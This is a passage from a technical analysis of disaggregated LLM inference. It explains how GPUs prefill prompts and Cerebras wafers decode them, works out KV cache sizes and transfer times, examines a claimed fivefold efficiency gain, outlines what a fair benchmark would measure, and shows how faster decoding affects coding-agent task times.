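Ordinary network software copies data through the operating system at both ends, which takes time and occupies the processor. RDMA avoids this copying. The receiving machine reserves some memory and gives the sender its address. The sender's network card then reads the cache from GPU memory, and the receiver's card writes it into the reserved memory. The joint design uses RoCE, a version of RDMA that runs over Ethernet. Cerebras also needs a conversion at its end. According to Xie and colleagues, a card with a reprogrammable chip translates between the wafer's own signals and standard Ethernet.

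Nvidia's *Disaggregated Inference Communication Guide*, part of Dynamo's documentation, says that production systems require RDMA. It reports a time to first token of about 98 seconds over TCP, the ordinary internet protocol, and 0.2 to 0.5 seconds with RDMA. Even a 10 Gb/s link could carry a 3.7 GB cache in 3 seconds, so unless the test used a far larger cache, most of the 98 seconds probably went to software and copying rather than to a slow link.

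When both pools consist of GPUs, Dynamo normally uses an Nvidia library called NIXL for this transfer. Nvidia's *KV Cache Transfer* lists NIXL as the default for TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference engine. The joint design uses Cerebras' KVPortal instead, although KVPortal could use parts of NIXL internally.

According to Talpade, Cerebras offers KVPortal to data center operators in two packages. The full software stack suits operators who want to start quickly. It includes a framework that routes requests and monitors the machines, a prefill engine that runs on open-source software such as vLLM or SGLang, the Cerebras decode engine, and KVPortal. The decode-only kit contains the decode engine, KVPortal, and a mock decode machine that lets engineers test their software without a CS-3. The operator supplies the rest.

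The Nvidia design looks more like the decode-only kit because it uses Dynamo as the routing framework. Talpade says the kit comes with an example integration for an unnamed open-source framework, which could be Dynamo. An operator who already runs Dynamo would probably have less to change than one adopting a new stack. Amazon Web Services, Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute already had early access to the Cerebras software in November.

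### How large the cache is and how long it takes to send

For ordinary attention, the size of the cache in bytes is:

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A KV head is a set of keys and values that one or more attention heads use, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains.

GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, each with 8 KV heads of dimension 64. Half of the layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens, so their cache stops growing at about 5 MB in total. The other 18 use full attention, and with 2-byte values their cache takes 2 × 18 × 8 × 64 × 2 = 36,864 bytes per token, or about 3.7 GB for 100,000 tokens.

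A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 GB per second, so the transfer would take about 74 milliseconds. Other models give very different results:

| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens | Time at 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, 2-byte values | 37 KB | 3.7 GB | 74 ms |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2-byte values | 328 KB | 32.8 GB | 655 ms |
| Kimi K3, 1-byte values | 14 KB | 1.8 GB | 36 ms |

Llama 3.1 70B is an older model with 80 full-attention layers and a head dimension of 128. Kimi K3 is more than 20 times as large but has a much smaller cache, because it compresses the keys and values and has only 24 full-attention layers. Its cache total includes about 0.4 GB, at four bytes per number, for the fixed-size summaries in its linear-attention layers. The wafers need these summaries too. Talpade says KVPortal moves intermediate model state "including key-value caches", a description that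 could also cover these summaries.

The 400 Gb/s figure is an assumption, because the companies have not published the speed of the connection. Each of the rack's 18 compute trays has four network cards, one per GPU, and each card supports RoCE and carries up to 800 Gb/s, according to Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*. Nvidia's *Network Logical Architecture* describes each card as running as two 400 Gb/s connections, so the example uses half a card. A full card would send the GPT-OSS cache in 37 milliseconds.

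One CS-3 can take in 150 GB per second, so it would need 25 milliseconds to receive the cache. GPT-OSS-120B is too large for a single wafer, so several CS-3s could each receive the cache for their own layers at the same time, which could make the transfer even faster.

Real links also fall short of their rated speed. Slides hosted by the IETF, the internet's main standards body, give results for Mooncake, a Chinese system for storing and moving caches. It sent a 40 GB cache at 87 GB per second over four 200 Gb/s links, which is 87 percent of the rated speed. At that efficiency, the 74-millisecond transfer would take 85 milliseconds. Over eight 400 Gb/s links, Mooncake reached 190 GB per second, less than half of the rated speed, so adding links doesn't reduce the time in proportion.

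#### Sending one layer at a time

The GPUs don't have to finish prefill before they start sending. A layer's part of the cache is complete as soon as the GPUs have run the prompt through that layer, so KVPortal could send it while they work on the next one. If prefill takes time P, the whole transfer takes time X and the cache is spread evenly over L layers, then:

- sending the cache in one piece at the end takes P + X;
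- sending it layer by layer takes about max(P, X) + min(P, X) ÷ L.

Suppose prefill takes 500 milliseconds. The wafers would have the GPT-OSS cache after 574 milliseconds if the GPUs sent it in one piece, and after 504 if they sent the 18 layers separately, because only the last layer would be sent after prefill ended.

However, the receiving machine has to set aside memory before the data arrives. If an answer has 1,000 tokens and the wafers generate 2,000 per second, decode takes 0.5 seconds. With a single transfer at the end, the request takes up space on the wafers for 0.57 seconds. Layer-by-layer sending raises this to about 1 second, half of it while the GPUs are still working on the prompt. The user gets the answer 70 milliseconds sooner, but the wafers can serve over 40 percent fewer requests if memory is what limits them. Reserving space one layer at a time would recover some of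 this loss. The best choice depends on how full the wafers are. Cerebras has not disclosed which method KVPortal uses, and the phrase "streaming the model's working state between machines mid-request" in Zheng's abstract fits either.

### Where the method came from

For years, most services ran prefill and decode on the same GPUs, so a long prompt from one user could interrupt everyone else's answers. Engineers reduced the problem with chunked prefill, which cuts a prompt into pieces and processes each piece together with other users' decode steps. Doubleword's *The case for disaggregated LLM serving* argues that this works less well in practice than in theory. The two stages strain different parts of the GPU, so combining them should add little time, but the GPU has to read the cache of all the earlier pieces again for each new one.

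Three research projects then argued for running prefill and decode on separate machines. Patel and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft and the University of Washington proposed Splitwise, which they calculated could deliver 1.4 times the throughput at 20 percent lower cost, or 2.35 times the throughput for the same cost and power. One of their designs used newer H100 GPUs for prefill and older A100s for decode, so the idea of using different hardware for each stage predates the Cerebras systems. Both chips were from Nvidia, however, and could run the same software.

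Zhong and colleagues (2024) built DistServe, which chooses the number of GPUs and the way to split the model separately for each stage. They reported that it handled up to 7.4 times as many requests as earlier systems within the same limits on waiting time. They also accounted for the network when placing the two pools, as GeekRadar notes. On a slow network, DistServe puts matching parts of the prefill and decode copies in the same server, so the cache can travel over the server's fast internal links. The joint design can't do that today because a CS-3 and a GPU rack are separate machines. The companies are studying NVLink Fusion partly for this reason.

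Mooncake, from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, is built around the cache. It pools the spare main memory and drives of a GPU cluster to store caches, and sends requests to the machines that can use the stored caches most effectively. Qin and colleagues (2024) reported that it let Moonshot's Kimi chatbot handle 75 percent more requests. Splitwise, by Patel and colleagues, had already sent the cache layer by layer for longer prompts, although Luu links this method to Mooncake in *Disaggregated Inference, Part 2*. For short prompts, Splitwise sent the cache in one piece because there was too little delay to hide.

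#### Research on machines that differ

Most of this work moved caches between GPUs from one company. Recent research covers more varied hardware, but little of it deals with a pairing as unusual as a GPU and a wafer. Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a system that runs prefill and decode on GPUs from different makers. Its transfer module makes the data compatible between them, which is close to what KVPortal has to do.

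*fabric-lib* (2025), a paper on software from the AI search company Perplexity, deals with differences between network cards. Nvidia's ConnectX cards can deliver data in order, but Amazon's don't guarantee the order. If a sender transmits a cache and then a short message to signal that it is complete, the message could arrive first on an unordered network, and decode would start with part of the cache missing. With fabric-lib, each write carries a small marker, and the receiver counts markers until it has the expected number. The method works on both kinds of card and lets any prefill machine send to any decode machine, so an operator can add machines without restarting the whole group.

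The Cerebras card is another kind of network hardware, so its engineers must have solved a similar problem, at least for AMD GPUs. Their production result with those GPUs is better evidence than any of the papers that such a transfer works, but it doesn't include transfer times.

### How failures show up in measurements

An operator can find most faults by recording when prefill ends, when the cache starts to move, when its last byte arrives and when each token leaves the wafers. Outside customers see only the tokens, so they should time the second as well as the first. Prefill produces the first token, and if a service returns it directly from the GPUs, a slow cache transfer appears only as a pause before the second.

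**A congested link** lengthens the time between the first and last byte of the cache. The delay grows with the size of the cache, while prefill and decode run at their normal speeds. Congestion is a real possibility in this design because the cards in one GB300 rack can together send 7.2 TB per second, while one CS-3 can receive 0.15 TB per second. Two GPUs sending at full speed are enough to overload it. If caches share links with the data that wafers pass to each other, a burst of transfers could also make answers already under way stutter. Nvidia's guide describes a partial remedy in which the router prefers decode machines in the same rack or zone as the prefill worker.

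When the **decode pool is full**, a request waits before its cache transfer starts, and the length of the wait depends little on the cache's size. Once an answer begins, it arrives at the usual speed. While requests wait, their finished caches collect in GPU memory until the workers have no room for new prompts. The GPUs then look idle even though users are waiting. An operator who saw only the long time to first token might add GPUs, which wouldn't help.

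**Mismatched formats** are harder to notice because every timing can look normal, although a serious mismatch produces obvious nonsense. GPU software usually stores the cache in blocks of tokens, while Cerebras divides a model by layer across regions of several wafers, so software has to rearrange the data. Both sides must also order the numbers and record each token's position in the same way. Cloudflare found that even different inference servers for GPUs need different information to start a transfer.

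A difference in precision between the machines is harder to notice. Chieng assumes an 8-bit cache on the wafers in the Kimi K3 example, but a GPU worker may produce 16-bit values. Converting them to 8 bits before sending halves the traffic, to 1.8 GB in the GPT-OSS example, but loses some detail. The GPUs may also calculate at 4 bits, so their keys and values differ slightly from those the wafers would have computed at 16. An engineer can check for the effects of these differences by running the same prompts on the combined system and on wafers alone, then comparing the next-token probabilities. If the gap grows with the length of the prompt, the cache is the likely cause.

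**Short prompts** may not be worth sending to the GPUs. A 200-token prompt to GPT-OSS-120B has a cache of about 12 MB, counting all 36 layers, which takes 0.24 milliseconds to send, so nearly all the added delay comes from routing, waiting and setting up the transfer. The wafers could process the prompt themselves. The model uses about 5.1 billion weights per token, so one CS-3 at its theoretical peak would need about 0.65 microseconds per prompt token for the basic calculations, while the 400 Gb/s link needs about 1.2 microseconds per token to deliver the cache. Using GPUs therefore helps less with speed than with keeping the wafers free for decode, and a short prompt would take up very little wafer time. With Kimi K3, even a ten-token prompt would require sending the 0.4 GB of fixed-size summaries, which takes about 9 milliseconds.

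According to Dynamo's 2025 documentation, the decode worker runs prefill itself if the uncached part of the prompt is shorter than a set limit or if the prefill queue is too long. CS-3 systems can run prefill, as they did before Cerebras added GPUs, but the companies don't say whether they ever do so in the joint design. A customer could check by sending prompts of increasing length. If the system switches prefill from wafers to GPUs at some length, the time to first token should jump there.

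### The cache at an agent's next step

After the wafers generate an answer, they hold the cache for the new tokens, which the GPUs lack. The agent's next prompt will contain those tokens, followed by the result of the tool call. Cerebras and Nvidia have not disclosed whether the system sends the new cache back to the GPUs or has them recompute it. Talpade writes that KVPortal transfers state "between prefill and decode engines", which would cover both directions, but describes a request's path only from the GPUs to the wafers.

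Suppose the agent's 100,000-token prompt led to 1,000 new tokens, and the tool returned 3,000 more. The next prompt has 104,000 tokens, and the work depends on what each pool has kept:

| What the system keeps or returns | Tokens to prefill | Cache to send to the wafers | Time at 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 104,000 | 3.8 GB | 77 ms |
| GPUs keep the prompt's cache | 4,000 | 3.8 GB | 77 ms |
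| GPUs keep it, and wafers return the new tokens' cache | 3,000 | 3.8 GB | 77 ms |
| GPUs and wafers both keep their caches | 4,000 | 0.1 GB | 2 ms |

Returning the new cache would take less than a millisecond here, but it would save the GPUs only 1,000 tokens of prefill. The benefit is larger for a reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens before each tool call, if those tokens stay in the conversation. Some services delete earlier reasoning from the next prompt, which makes the cache useless from the first deleted token onward because the text no longer matches.

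GPU-only systems have started to return caches from the decode machine to the prefill machine. AiSeek's *vLLM Adds Two-Way KV Transfer* (2026) describes this change to vLLM, the open-source engine that Cerebras' own stack can use for prefill. In Amazon Web Services' tests with one prefill and one decode machine, the change improved time to first token by up to 1.6 times for Qwen3-32B and up to 3.3 times for GLM-5, though typical gains are probably smaller. Cerebras' support for vLLM doesn't guarantee that its wafers can use the feature, because KVPortal would have to read the cache out of SRAM and rearrange it for the GPUs.

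Keeping the old cache on the wafers would save much more network time and make layer-by-layer sending less important. When the GPUs have only 4,000 tokens to prefill, they may finish in less than the 77 milliseconds it takes to send the full cache, so the computation would be too short to overlap with the whole transfer. The transfers would add almost 4 seconds to a task with 50 steps of this size. The wafers would need 25 seconds to generate the answers at 2,000 tokens per second, so the delay would be noticeable but not decisive.

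But SRAM is too scarce to hold caches for agents that are waiting on tools. In vLLM's two-way version, decode machines keep a cache for 480 seconds by default. In that time, the same space on the wafers could serve more than 800 requests like the one in the earlier example, each of which needs it for 0.57 seconds. Cerebras would therefore probably delete a cache soon after the answer ends, or move it to cheaper memory, and rely on the GPU side to keep the long history.

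Once the joint system is available in Cerebras Cloud, developers will be able to test whether the GPUs recompute the cache. They can keep the prompt and the tool result the same length, vary the length of the model's previous answer, and time the next response. If the wait grows steadily with the length of that answer, the GPUs are probably recomputing the cache.

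## How to size the two pools and test the efficiency claim

Cerebras and Nvidia promise greater throughput per megawatt from the joint system but have given no figure. The only published measurement that comes close is one Cerebras made in November with AMD GPUs instead of Nvidia's.

### The November measurement

On 14 November 2026, Cerebras changed how it served GPT-OSS-120B on a shared endpoint, a cloud address used by many customers. AMD Instinct GPUs took over prefill from the CS-3 systems, which had previously done all the work and now handled only decode. Talpade reports that throughput per megawatt rose fivefold with no loss in token generation speed. Cerebras had projected the same gain with Amazon's chips in March and, as SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026) reported, with AMD's in July.

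The baseline, set at 1 in Cerebras' chart, is the same endpoint just before the change. The chart runs from 14:15 to 18:30, which is four and a quarter hours in total for the periods before and after the change.

Measuring live traffic is a strength because Cerebras didn't choose prompts to suit the system, but customers may have sent different requests in the two periods. A live endpoint also serves only the requests that arrive, so its throughput per megawatt could rise fivefold only if it took on more traffic or used fewer wafers. Talpade doesn't explain which happened. If the wafers were partly idle beforehand, some of the gain could come from keeping them busier.

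Cerebras left out several other things that a reader would need:

- The traffic mix, meaning the lengths of prompts and answers and how much of each prompt was already in a cache.
- The number of GPUs and of CS-3s.
- The time to first token. Generation speed normally counts only what happens after the first token, so users may have waited longer for an answer to start.
- How it measured power, and whether the total includes the network and cooling.

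The result also doesn't compare the design with a GPU-only cluster. Suppose CS-3s alone serve one unit of tokens per megawatt and the combination serves five. GPUs alone might serve three units or twenty, and Cerebras' measurement is compatible with both. Which design is more efficient depends heavily on the speed each user gets. GPUs can't give one user 2,000 tokens per second on a large model, but at 50 tokens per second they could well serve more tokens per megawatt than the combination.

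Simulations suggest that the choice of baseline matters a lot. Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, gave every system the same power budget. Splitting the stages increased throughput by a factor of up to 1.82 on agent tasks, but only 1.29 on ordinary chat. With current GPUs, the gain was at most 75 percent. A GPU is already good at prefill, so moving that work elsewhere saves less than it does on a wafer. (The simulator leaves out queues, which could change these numbers.)

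The fivefold figure can't be applied to GB300 racks either, because their GPUs use a different amount of energy per prompt and the Nvidia version uses Dynamo to coordinate the machines. GPT-OSS-120B is also small by current standards, while a model like Kimi K3 needs dozens of wafers.

### A simple model of the gain

A little arithmetic shows what a fivefold gain would require. The model below is an illustration, not a reconstruction of Cerebras' test.

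Suppose a request takes up p seconds of a CS-3's time for prefill and d seconds for decode. These are shares of the machine's working time, not the waits a user sees, because a wafer handles many requests at once. If the CS-3 draws power P, the request uses P(p + d) of energy. If GPUs do the prefill with energy E, the total is Pd + E. With a fixed supply of power, throughput rises in proportion as energy per request falls, so the gain is:

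(p + d) / (d + E/P)

Even if GPU prefill used no energy, the gain could not exceed 1 + p/d. A fivefold gain therefore means p was at least four times d, so prefill had taken at least 80 percent of the wafers' time.

The power ratings give a rough estimate of E. Voltgrid News lists Lenovo's GB300 NVL72 rack at 135 kW, with peaks of 155 kW, and a CS-3 at up to 27 kW, so one rack draws about as much power as five CS-3s. The rack's peak at 4-bit precision is 8 quadrillion calculations per second per kilowatt, compared with 0.58 quadrillion for the CS-3 at 16-bit precision. At these peak rates, GPU prefill needs about a fourteenth of the energy. Real machines fall short of their peaks, and the GPU's advantage shrinks at higher precision, so the examples here assume a tenth. A fivefold gain then requires that prefill previously took 89 percent of wafer time.

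The type of GPU then makes a moderate difference. The fivefold gain would rise to 6.4-fold if a better GPU halved the energy for prefill, and fall to 3.5-fold if a worse one doubled it.

To see the effect of traffic, suppose one CS-3 can process 20,000 prompt tokens or generate 5,000 output tokens per second across all its users. These are invented round numbers for a small model that fits on one wafer. A request with 8,000 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens then has p = 0.4 seconds and d = 0.1 seconds.

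| Prompt tokens | Share already cached | Output tokens | Prefill's share of wafer time | Upper limit on gain | Gain with GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0% | 500 | 80% | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 32,000 | 0% | 500 | 94% | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| 32,000 | 95% | 500 | 44% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 8,000 | 0% | 4,000 | 33% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 142,000 | 95% | 444 | 80% | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 142,000 | 99% | 444 | 44% | 1.8 | 1.7 |

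The last two rows use the median prompt and output lengths that Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, found in recorded coding-agent sessions. They report that more than 95 percent of the prompt tokens in such sessions can come from a cache. The exact share matters a great deal. Between 95 and 99 percent, the amount of new text falls by a factor of five, and more than half of the gain disappears. So a long prompt alone doesn't make a request suitable for splitting. What counts is the amount of new text for each token of output. (The table ignores the extra work of attending to cached text, which would increase both p and d.)

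The hit rate depends on the system as well as the traffic. In one GB200 setup running MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found that 28.8 percent of tokens came from the cache, although 96 percent could have. Adding GPUs may improve the rate, because they have far more room than the wafers to keep old caches. If wafers alone could reuse 90 percent of the 142,000-token prompt and GPUs could reuse 95 percent, the gain would rise from 3.6 to 6.4.

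#### Gains the model omits

The formula doesn't count the benefit of stopping prefill and decode from interfering with each other on shared machines. In an example from Quilici and colleagues, the inference engine SGLang kept running prefill ahead of decode on some GPUs, which left others waiting. Forcing it to alternate between the two increased output throughput by 141 percent on DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the median time to first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

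Separate pools eliminate this interference. If interference had doubled the wafer time per request before the change, a fivefold gain would require prefill to have been only 60 percent of the useful work, rather than 80 percent. The SGLang case also shows that better scheduling can recover some of the loss without a second pool, so the fivefold figure depends partly on how well Cerebras had tuned its CS-3-only service.

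Moving prefill elsewhere also frees the SRAM that held its working data, which may let the wafers decode more requests at once. SemiAnalysis expects pairing with HBM-based machines to help considerably with the CS-4's limited memory.

The CS-4 also changes the baseline, because Cerebras (2026) advertises up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3. If that applied equally to prefill, the wafers would need no more energy for prompts than the GPUs in this example, and the split would save no energy. A tenfold improvement in prefill is unlikely, since each wafer's peak computing speed only about doubles. The split could still be valuable if decode improves much more than prefill. The CS-3 result is therefore a poor guide to whether the split would save energy with the CS-4.

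### Setting the ratio of GPUs to wafers

The two pools are in balance when they can finish the same number of requests per second. For the GPUs, this depends on new prompt tokens, and for the wafers, on output tokens:

GPUs per CS-3 = (new prompt tokens ÷ output tokens) × (CS-3 decode rate ÷ GPU prefill rate)

In the example, a CS-3 uses 1.35 joules per prompt token, so a GPU that uses a tenth as much energy needs 0.135 joules. Each GPU's share of the rack's power is 1.875 kW, so it prefills about 13,900 tokens per second. With 8,000 new prompt tokens and 500 output tokens per request, the operator needs 5.8 GPUs for each CS-3.

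To serve 100 such requests per second, the operator would need ten CS-3s and 58 GPUs, or about four-fifths of a GB300 rack. The ten CS-3s and a full rack draw 405 kW. Using only CS-3s, the operator would need 50 of them, drawing 1,350 kW. The efficiency gain is 3.3 times rather than the 3.6 in the table because a fifth of the rack is idle.

These are ratings, and actual use is often lower. According to Voltgrid News, a rack with two CS-3s is rated at 55 kW but averages 47 kW when it runs only inference. At that average, with the GPU rack still at its full rating, the gain in the example falls slightly, to 3.2. The ratings also leave out some of what a site has to power, such as cooling. The GB300 rack is cooled entirely by liquid, while the CS-3 rack uses water for most of its heat and air for the rest.

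Published GPU-only systems also differ in their ratio of prefill to decode GPUs. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Quilici and colleagues describe a GB200 setup with 16 GPUs for prefill and 12 for decode, and a GB300 setup with 24 and 16. An operator can't copy these ratios for the joint system, because a wafer decodes at a very different rate from a GPU.

#### When the traffic changes

The table shows what happens to the cluster of ten CS-3s and one full rack when the average request changes:

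| Change | Requests per second | GPUs in use | CS-3s in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | 100% |
| New prompt text doubles | 62 | 100% | 62% |
| Output doubles | 50 | 40% | 100% |
| Both double | 50 | 80% | 100% |

If the new prompt text and the output grow at the same rate, the ratio still works and the operator only needs more of both machines. If only one grows, part of the cluster is idle.

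Which machines sit idle matters because idle GPUs can do other work. When output doubles, 43 of the 72 GPUs are free. They can't help the wafers with decode at wafer speed, but the operator can use them to train a model or serve slower, cheaper requests on their own.

When prompts get longer, nearly four CS-3s are idle. They could help with prefill, but they would add only about 75,000 prompt tokens per second to the rack's one million, at ten times the energy per token. An operator might accept this during a short peak, since an idle machine uses power anyway. Doing so regularly would give up most of the savings from the split.

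Having too many GPUs is therefore safer than having too many wafers, provided the operator has other work for the GPUs. This is especially true for large models, because the decode pool can grow only in whole groups of wafers. Under Chieng's plan for Kimi K3, one group has 59 wafers, so each additional group of CS-3s would draw up to 1.6 MW. An operator can add GPUs in much smaller steps.

Agents produce bursts of traffic, so an operator should size the GPU pool for busy minutes rather than the daily average. Of the sessions that Quilici and colleagues recorded, 44 percent included at least one subagent, a helper that the main agent starts for part of the task. A subagent usually begins with fresh context, so several starting together can send a lot of uncached text to the GPUs. The time to first token rises first, and the wafers may briefly run out of work. The operator should also watch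 the queue in front of each pool.

### When one pool is the better choice

When Cerebras (2026) announced its work with Amazon in March, it recommended disaggregated inference for "large, stable workloads". It wrote that most customers run a mix of workloads with different ratios of prefill to decode, for which the aggregated approach "is still ideal". It expected most customers to want both setups so that they could send each workload to the one that suits it.

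By November, Cerebras had become more ambitious. Talpade says it plans to use disaggregated inference across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027, in its own cloud and at partners' sites. This plan is compatible with its earlier position, because a large cloud combines traffic from many customers, which smooths out their differences, while a single company with one cluster may see its traffic mix change from hour to hour.

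Even when traffic is steady, a small deployment can lose the efficiency gain. Suppose a company needs only 10 of the example requests per second. Five CS-3s could handle the whole workload and would draw 135 kW. The split version needs one CS-3 and about six GPUs, but if the company has to buy a full GB300 rack and has no other use for it, the total is 162 kW, more than the five CS-3s draw. If other work uses the rest of the rack, this workload's share is about 38 kW and the company gets the full gain.

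A reasoning model that gets short questions and writes long answers is also a poor candidate, since there is little prefill to move. Forys and colleagues likewise found that splitting the stages begins to help only when prefill is a large part of the work.

Users who care mainly about speed face a different trade-off. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) modeled a system with Nvidia A100 GPUs for prefill and a GroqRack, a rack of SRAM-based chips from Groq, for decode. The split was faster for most practical workloads, even over a slow 25 Gb/s link. It was slower when sending the cache took longer than the faster decode saved, so a request needed enough output relative to its prompt. An operator can't expect the largest power savings and the largest speed gain from the same traffic, because the power savings over wafers alone grow with more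 new prompt text per output token, while the speed gain over GPUs alone grows with more output.

### What a fair test would measure

Two public benchmarks already replay recorded sessions of coding agents on real hardware. AgentX is part of InferenceX, a benchmark suite from SemiAnalysis, and AA-AgentPerf comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware. *About InferenceX* lists chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, but none from Cerebras. Hardware makers can submit systems to AA-AgentPerf. Both benchmarks include Kimi K3, so that model would be a natural choice for a first comparison.

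The benchmarks count different power toward a megawatt. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* counts the measured power of the GPU chips and their HBM, which leaves out other processors, network equipment and cooling. Nvidia reports its AgentX results per provisioned megawatt, meaning the power an operator has set aside for the machines. Comparing the chip-only figure for GPUs with the CS-3's 27 kW, which covers a complete system, would make the wafers look less efficient than they are.

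Talpade doesn't specify which tokens the fivefold throughput figure counts. Artificial Analysis counts both input and output tokens, including cached input. In a request with AgentX's median lengths, output makes up only 0.3 percent of that total, so a system could have very high throughput by this measure while generating little text.

The comparison has to use the same output speed per user on both systems, because GPU throughput drops steeply as that speed rises. In AMD's published results for MiniMax-M3 on its own GPUs, with separate prefill and decode workers, throughput per GPU fell from about 5,000 tokens per second to 300 as the speed for each user rose from 60 to 150 tokens per second. A system near its speed limit has such low throughput that almost any competitor looks good against it. Nvidia measured up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on Vera Rubin as on GB300 at 160 tokens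 per second per user, a gap so large that GB300 was probably close to its limit.

The speed ranges of GPUs and wafers may hardly overlap. In Nvidia's results for Kimi K3, GB300 racks reached about 215 tokens per second per user, while Chieng gives 1,000 to more than 2,000 for models of that size on wafers. A fair test should therefore run the joint system at GPU speeds too, with as many users as it can support. Above those speeds, the joint system can't be compared with GPUs, and the useful result is how much more power each increase in speed requires.

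The comparison should also include the time to first token. At 2,000 tokens per second, a wafer generates a 444-token answer in 0.22 seconds. If the user first waits 2 seconds for the first token, the overall rate is only 200 tokens per second. InferenceX calculates this overall rate and calls it "E2E normalized interactivity". Quilici and colleagues expect most services for agents to keep the wait between 0.2 and 5 seconds for 90 percent of requests.

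SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* gives rules for comparing systems, and most of them apply here. For the joint design, a fair test would need:

1. Four systems with the same power budget: CS-3s alone, GB300 GPUs running both stages together, GB300 GPUs in separate pools, and the joint system.
2. The same model, numerical precision and speculative decoding on each. AMD compared its GPUs at 4 bits with Nvidia's at 8 bits, which makes it hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the hardware.
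3. The same recorded sessions, with separate counts of new prompt tokens, cached prompt tokens and output tokens.
4. Metered power for all the equipment, including idle machines, the network and cooling.
5. Throughput per megawatt at several speeds per user, along with the time to first token for the slowest requests.
6. The number of GPUs and wafers, and how busy each pool was.
7. A second run with a different mix of prompts and outputs on the same machines, to show what a change in traffic costs.

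Each run also needs time to settle. AgentX fills the caches before measuring for an hour, while AA-AgentPerf requires at least ten minutes of steady operation at each load. Cerebras' November chart covers more time than either, but its main weakness is that the traffic was uncontrolled.

The tester should also check that the answers are correct. AgentX can't be used for this because it replaces the original prompts with synthetic text to protect users' privacy. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in SGLang that put parts of the cache in the wrong place when the prefill and decode machines divided the model differently. In a test with 128 facts hidden in long prompts, the system found only 2 before the fault was repaired and all 128 afterward. A speed test would have missed the fault. The joint design especially needs a check of its answers because it has to rearrange caches between very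 different machines.

Outsiders will be able to do part of this work through Cerebras Cloud. The AgentX software is public and can send its sessions to any compatible web address, if the service accepts its settings. They could use it to measure output speed and time to first token under agent traffic. Testing the claim about throughput per megawatt also requires power readings, which only Cerebras, Nvidia or a customer with its own cluster can supply.

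## What faster output changes for an AI agent

Faster decode shortens only part of an agent's work. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), the company estimates how long a coding task takes by adding four things:

output tokens ÷ output speed + prefill tokens ÷ prefill speed + tool time + network time

On a busy service, the agent also waits in a queue before prefill starts. A wafer speeds up output generation, but the other delays depend on the GPUs, the network and whatever tools the agent calls.

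### The time budget of a task

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps. In each step, it waits 1 second for the first token (including queueing, prefill and network time), writes 500 tokens, and spends 2 seconds on a tool call. At 100 tokens per second, each step takes 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 seconds, so the task takes 160 seconds. At 2,000 tokens per second, decode takes 0.25 seconds per step instead of 5, and the task takes 65 seconds, so a 20-fold increase in decode speed makes the task only about 2.5 times faster.

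These assumptions are close to what a current service delivers. Vercel, a cloud company that passes developers' requests on to AI providers, lists OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* at 1.1 seconds of latency and 84 tokens per second.

If decode takes D seconds of a task, everything else takes F seconds, and decode becomes s times faster, the whole task speeds up by:

(F + D) / (F + D/s)

Even with instant decode, the gain can't exceed 1 + D/F, which is 2.7 in this example. Other tasks have very different limits. The table keeps the 1-second wait and changes the rest:

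| Task | 100 tokens/s | 300 tokens/s | 750 tokens/s | 2,000 tokens/s | Gain from 100 to 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, 500 tokens and 2 s of tools each | 160 s | 93 s | 73 s | 65 s | 2.5 |
| Long reasoning: 5 steps, 8,000 tokens and 2 s of tools each | 415 s | 148 s | 68 s | 35 s | 11.9 |
| Web requests: 20 steps, 200 tokens and 5 s of tools each | 160 s | 133 s | 125 s | 122 s | 1.3 |
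| Slow tests: 20 steps, 500 tokens and 30 s of tools each | 720 s | 653 s | 633 s | 625 s | 1.2 |

The agent with slow tests saves 95 seconds, the same as the agent in the first row, but hardly anyone would notice that in a task of more than ten minutes. The first increases in speed save the most time. In the first task, going from 100 to 300 tokens per second saves 70 percent as much time as going from 100 to 2,000. Only the long-reasoning task still gets much faster beyond 750 tokens per second.

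Once decode is this fast, the GPU side of the joint design matters more for an agent than the wafers do. In the first task at 2,000 tokens per second, the waits for the first token total 20 seconds, while decode takes only 5. Halving the waits would save 10 seconds, whereas doubling the output speed again, which is roughly what SemiAnalysis expects from the CS-4, would save 2.5 seconds.

When OpenAI first put a model on Cerebras hardware, it found that model speed was only part of the problem and reworked its software as well. It kept one connection open instead of making a new one for each request and made other changes, which together cut the overhead of each round trip by 80 percent and the time to first token by half. OpenAI planned to give its other models the same improvements, since the improvements don't depend on the chip.

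An agent can also use the speed to do more work in the same time. At 2,000 tokens per second, the agent in the first task could take 49 steps in 160 seconds, or write 10,000 tokens per step instead of 500. That might let it check its work more thoroughly, though the customer would pay for the extra tokens.

### What OpenAI has sold

OpenAI has offered fast output in several forms since February, and not only on Cerebras machines:

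| Service | Launch in 2026 | Hardware | Top output speed | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February | Cerebras | Over 1,000 tokens/s, later over 1,200 | ChatGPT Pro subscribers and a few API partners |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | August | Cerebras | 750 tokens/s, 14 times Standard | Selected API customers |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | Around 1 October | Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | 8 times Standard | API and eligible ChatGPT Work and Codex users |
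| GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast | October | Not stated | 300 tokens/s, 8 times Standard in Codex | API and Codex, for eligible customers |

#### Codex-Spark

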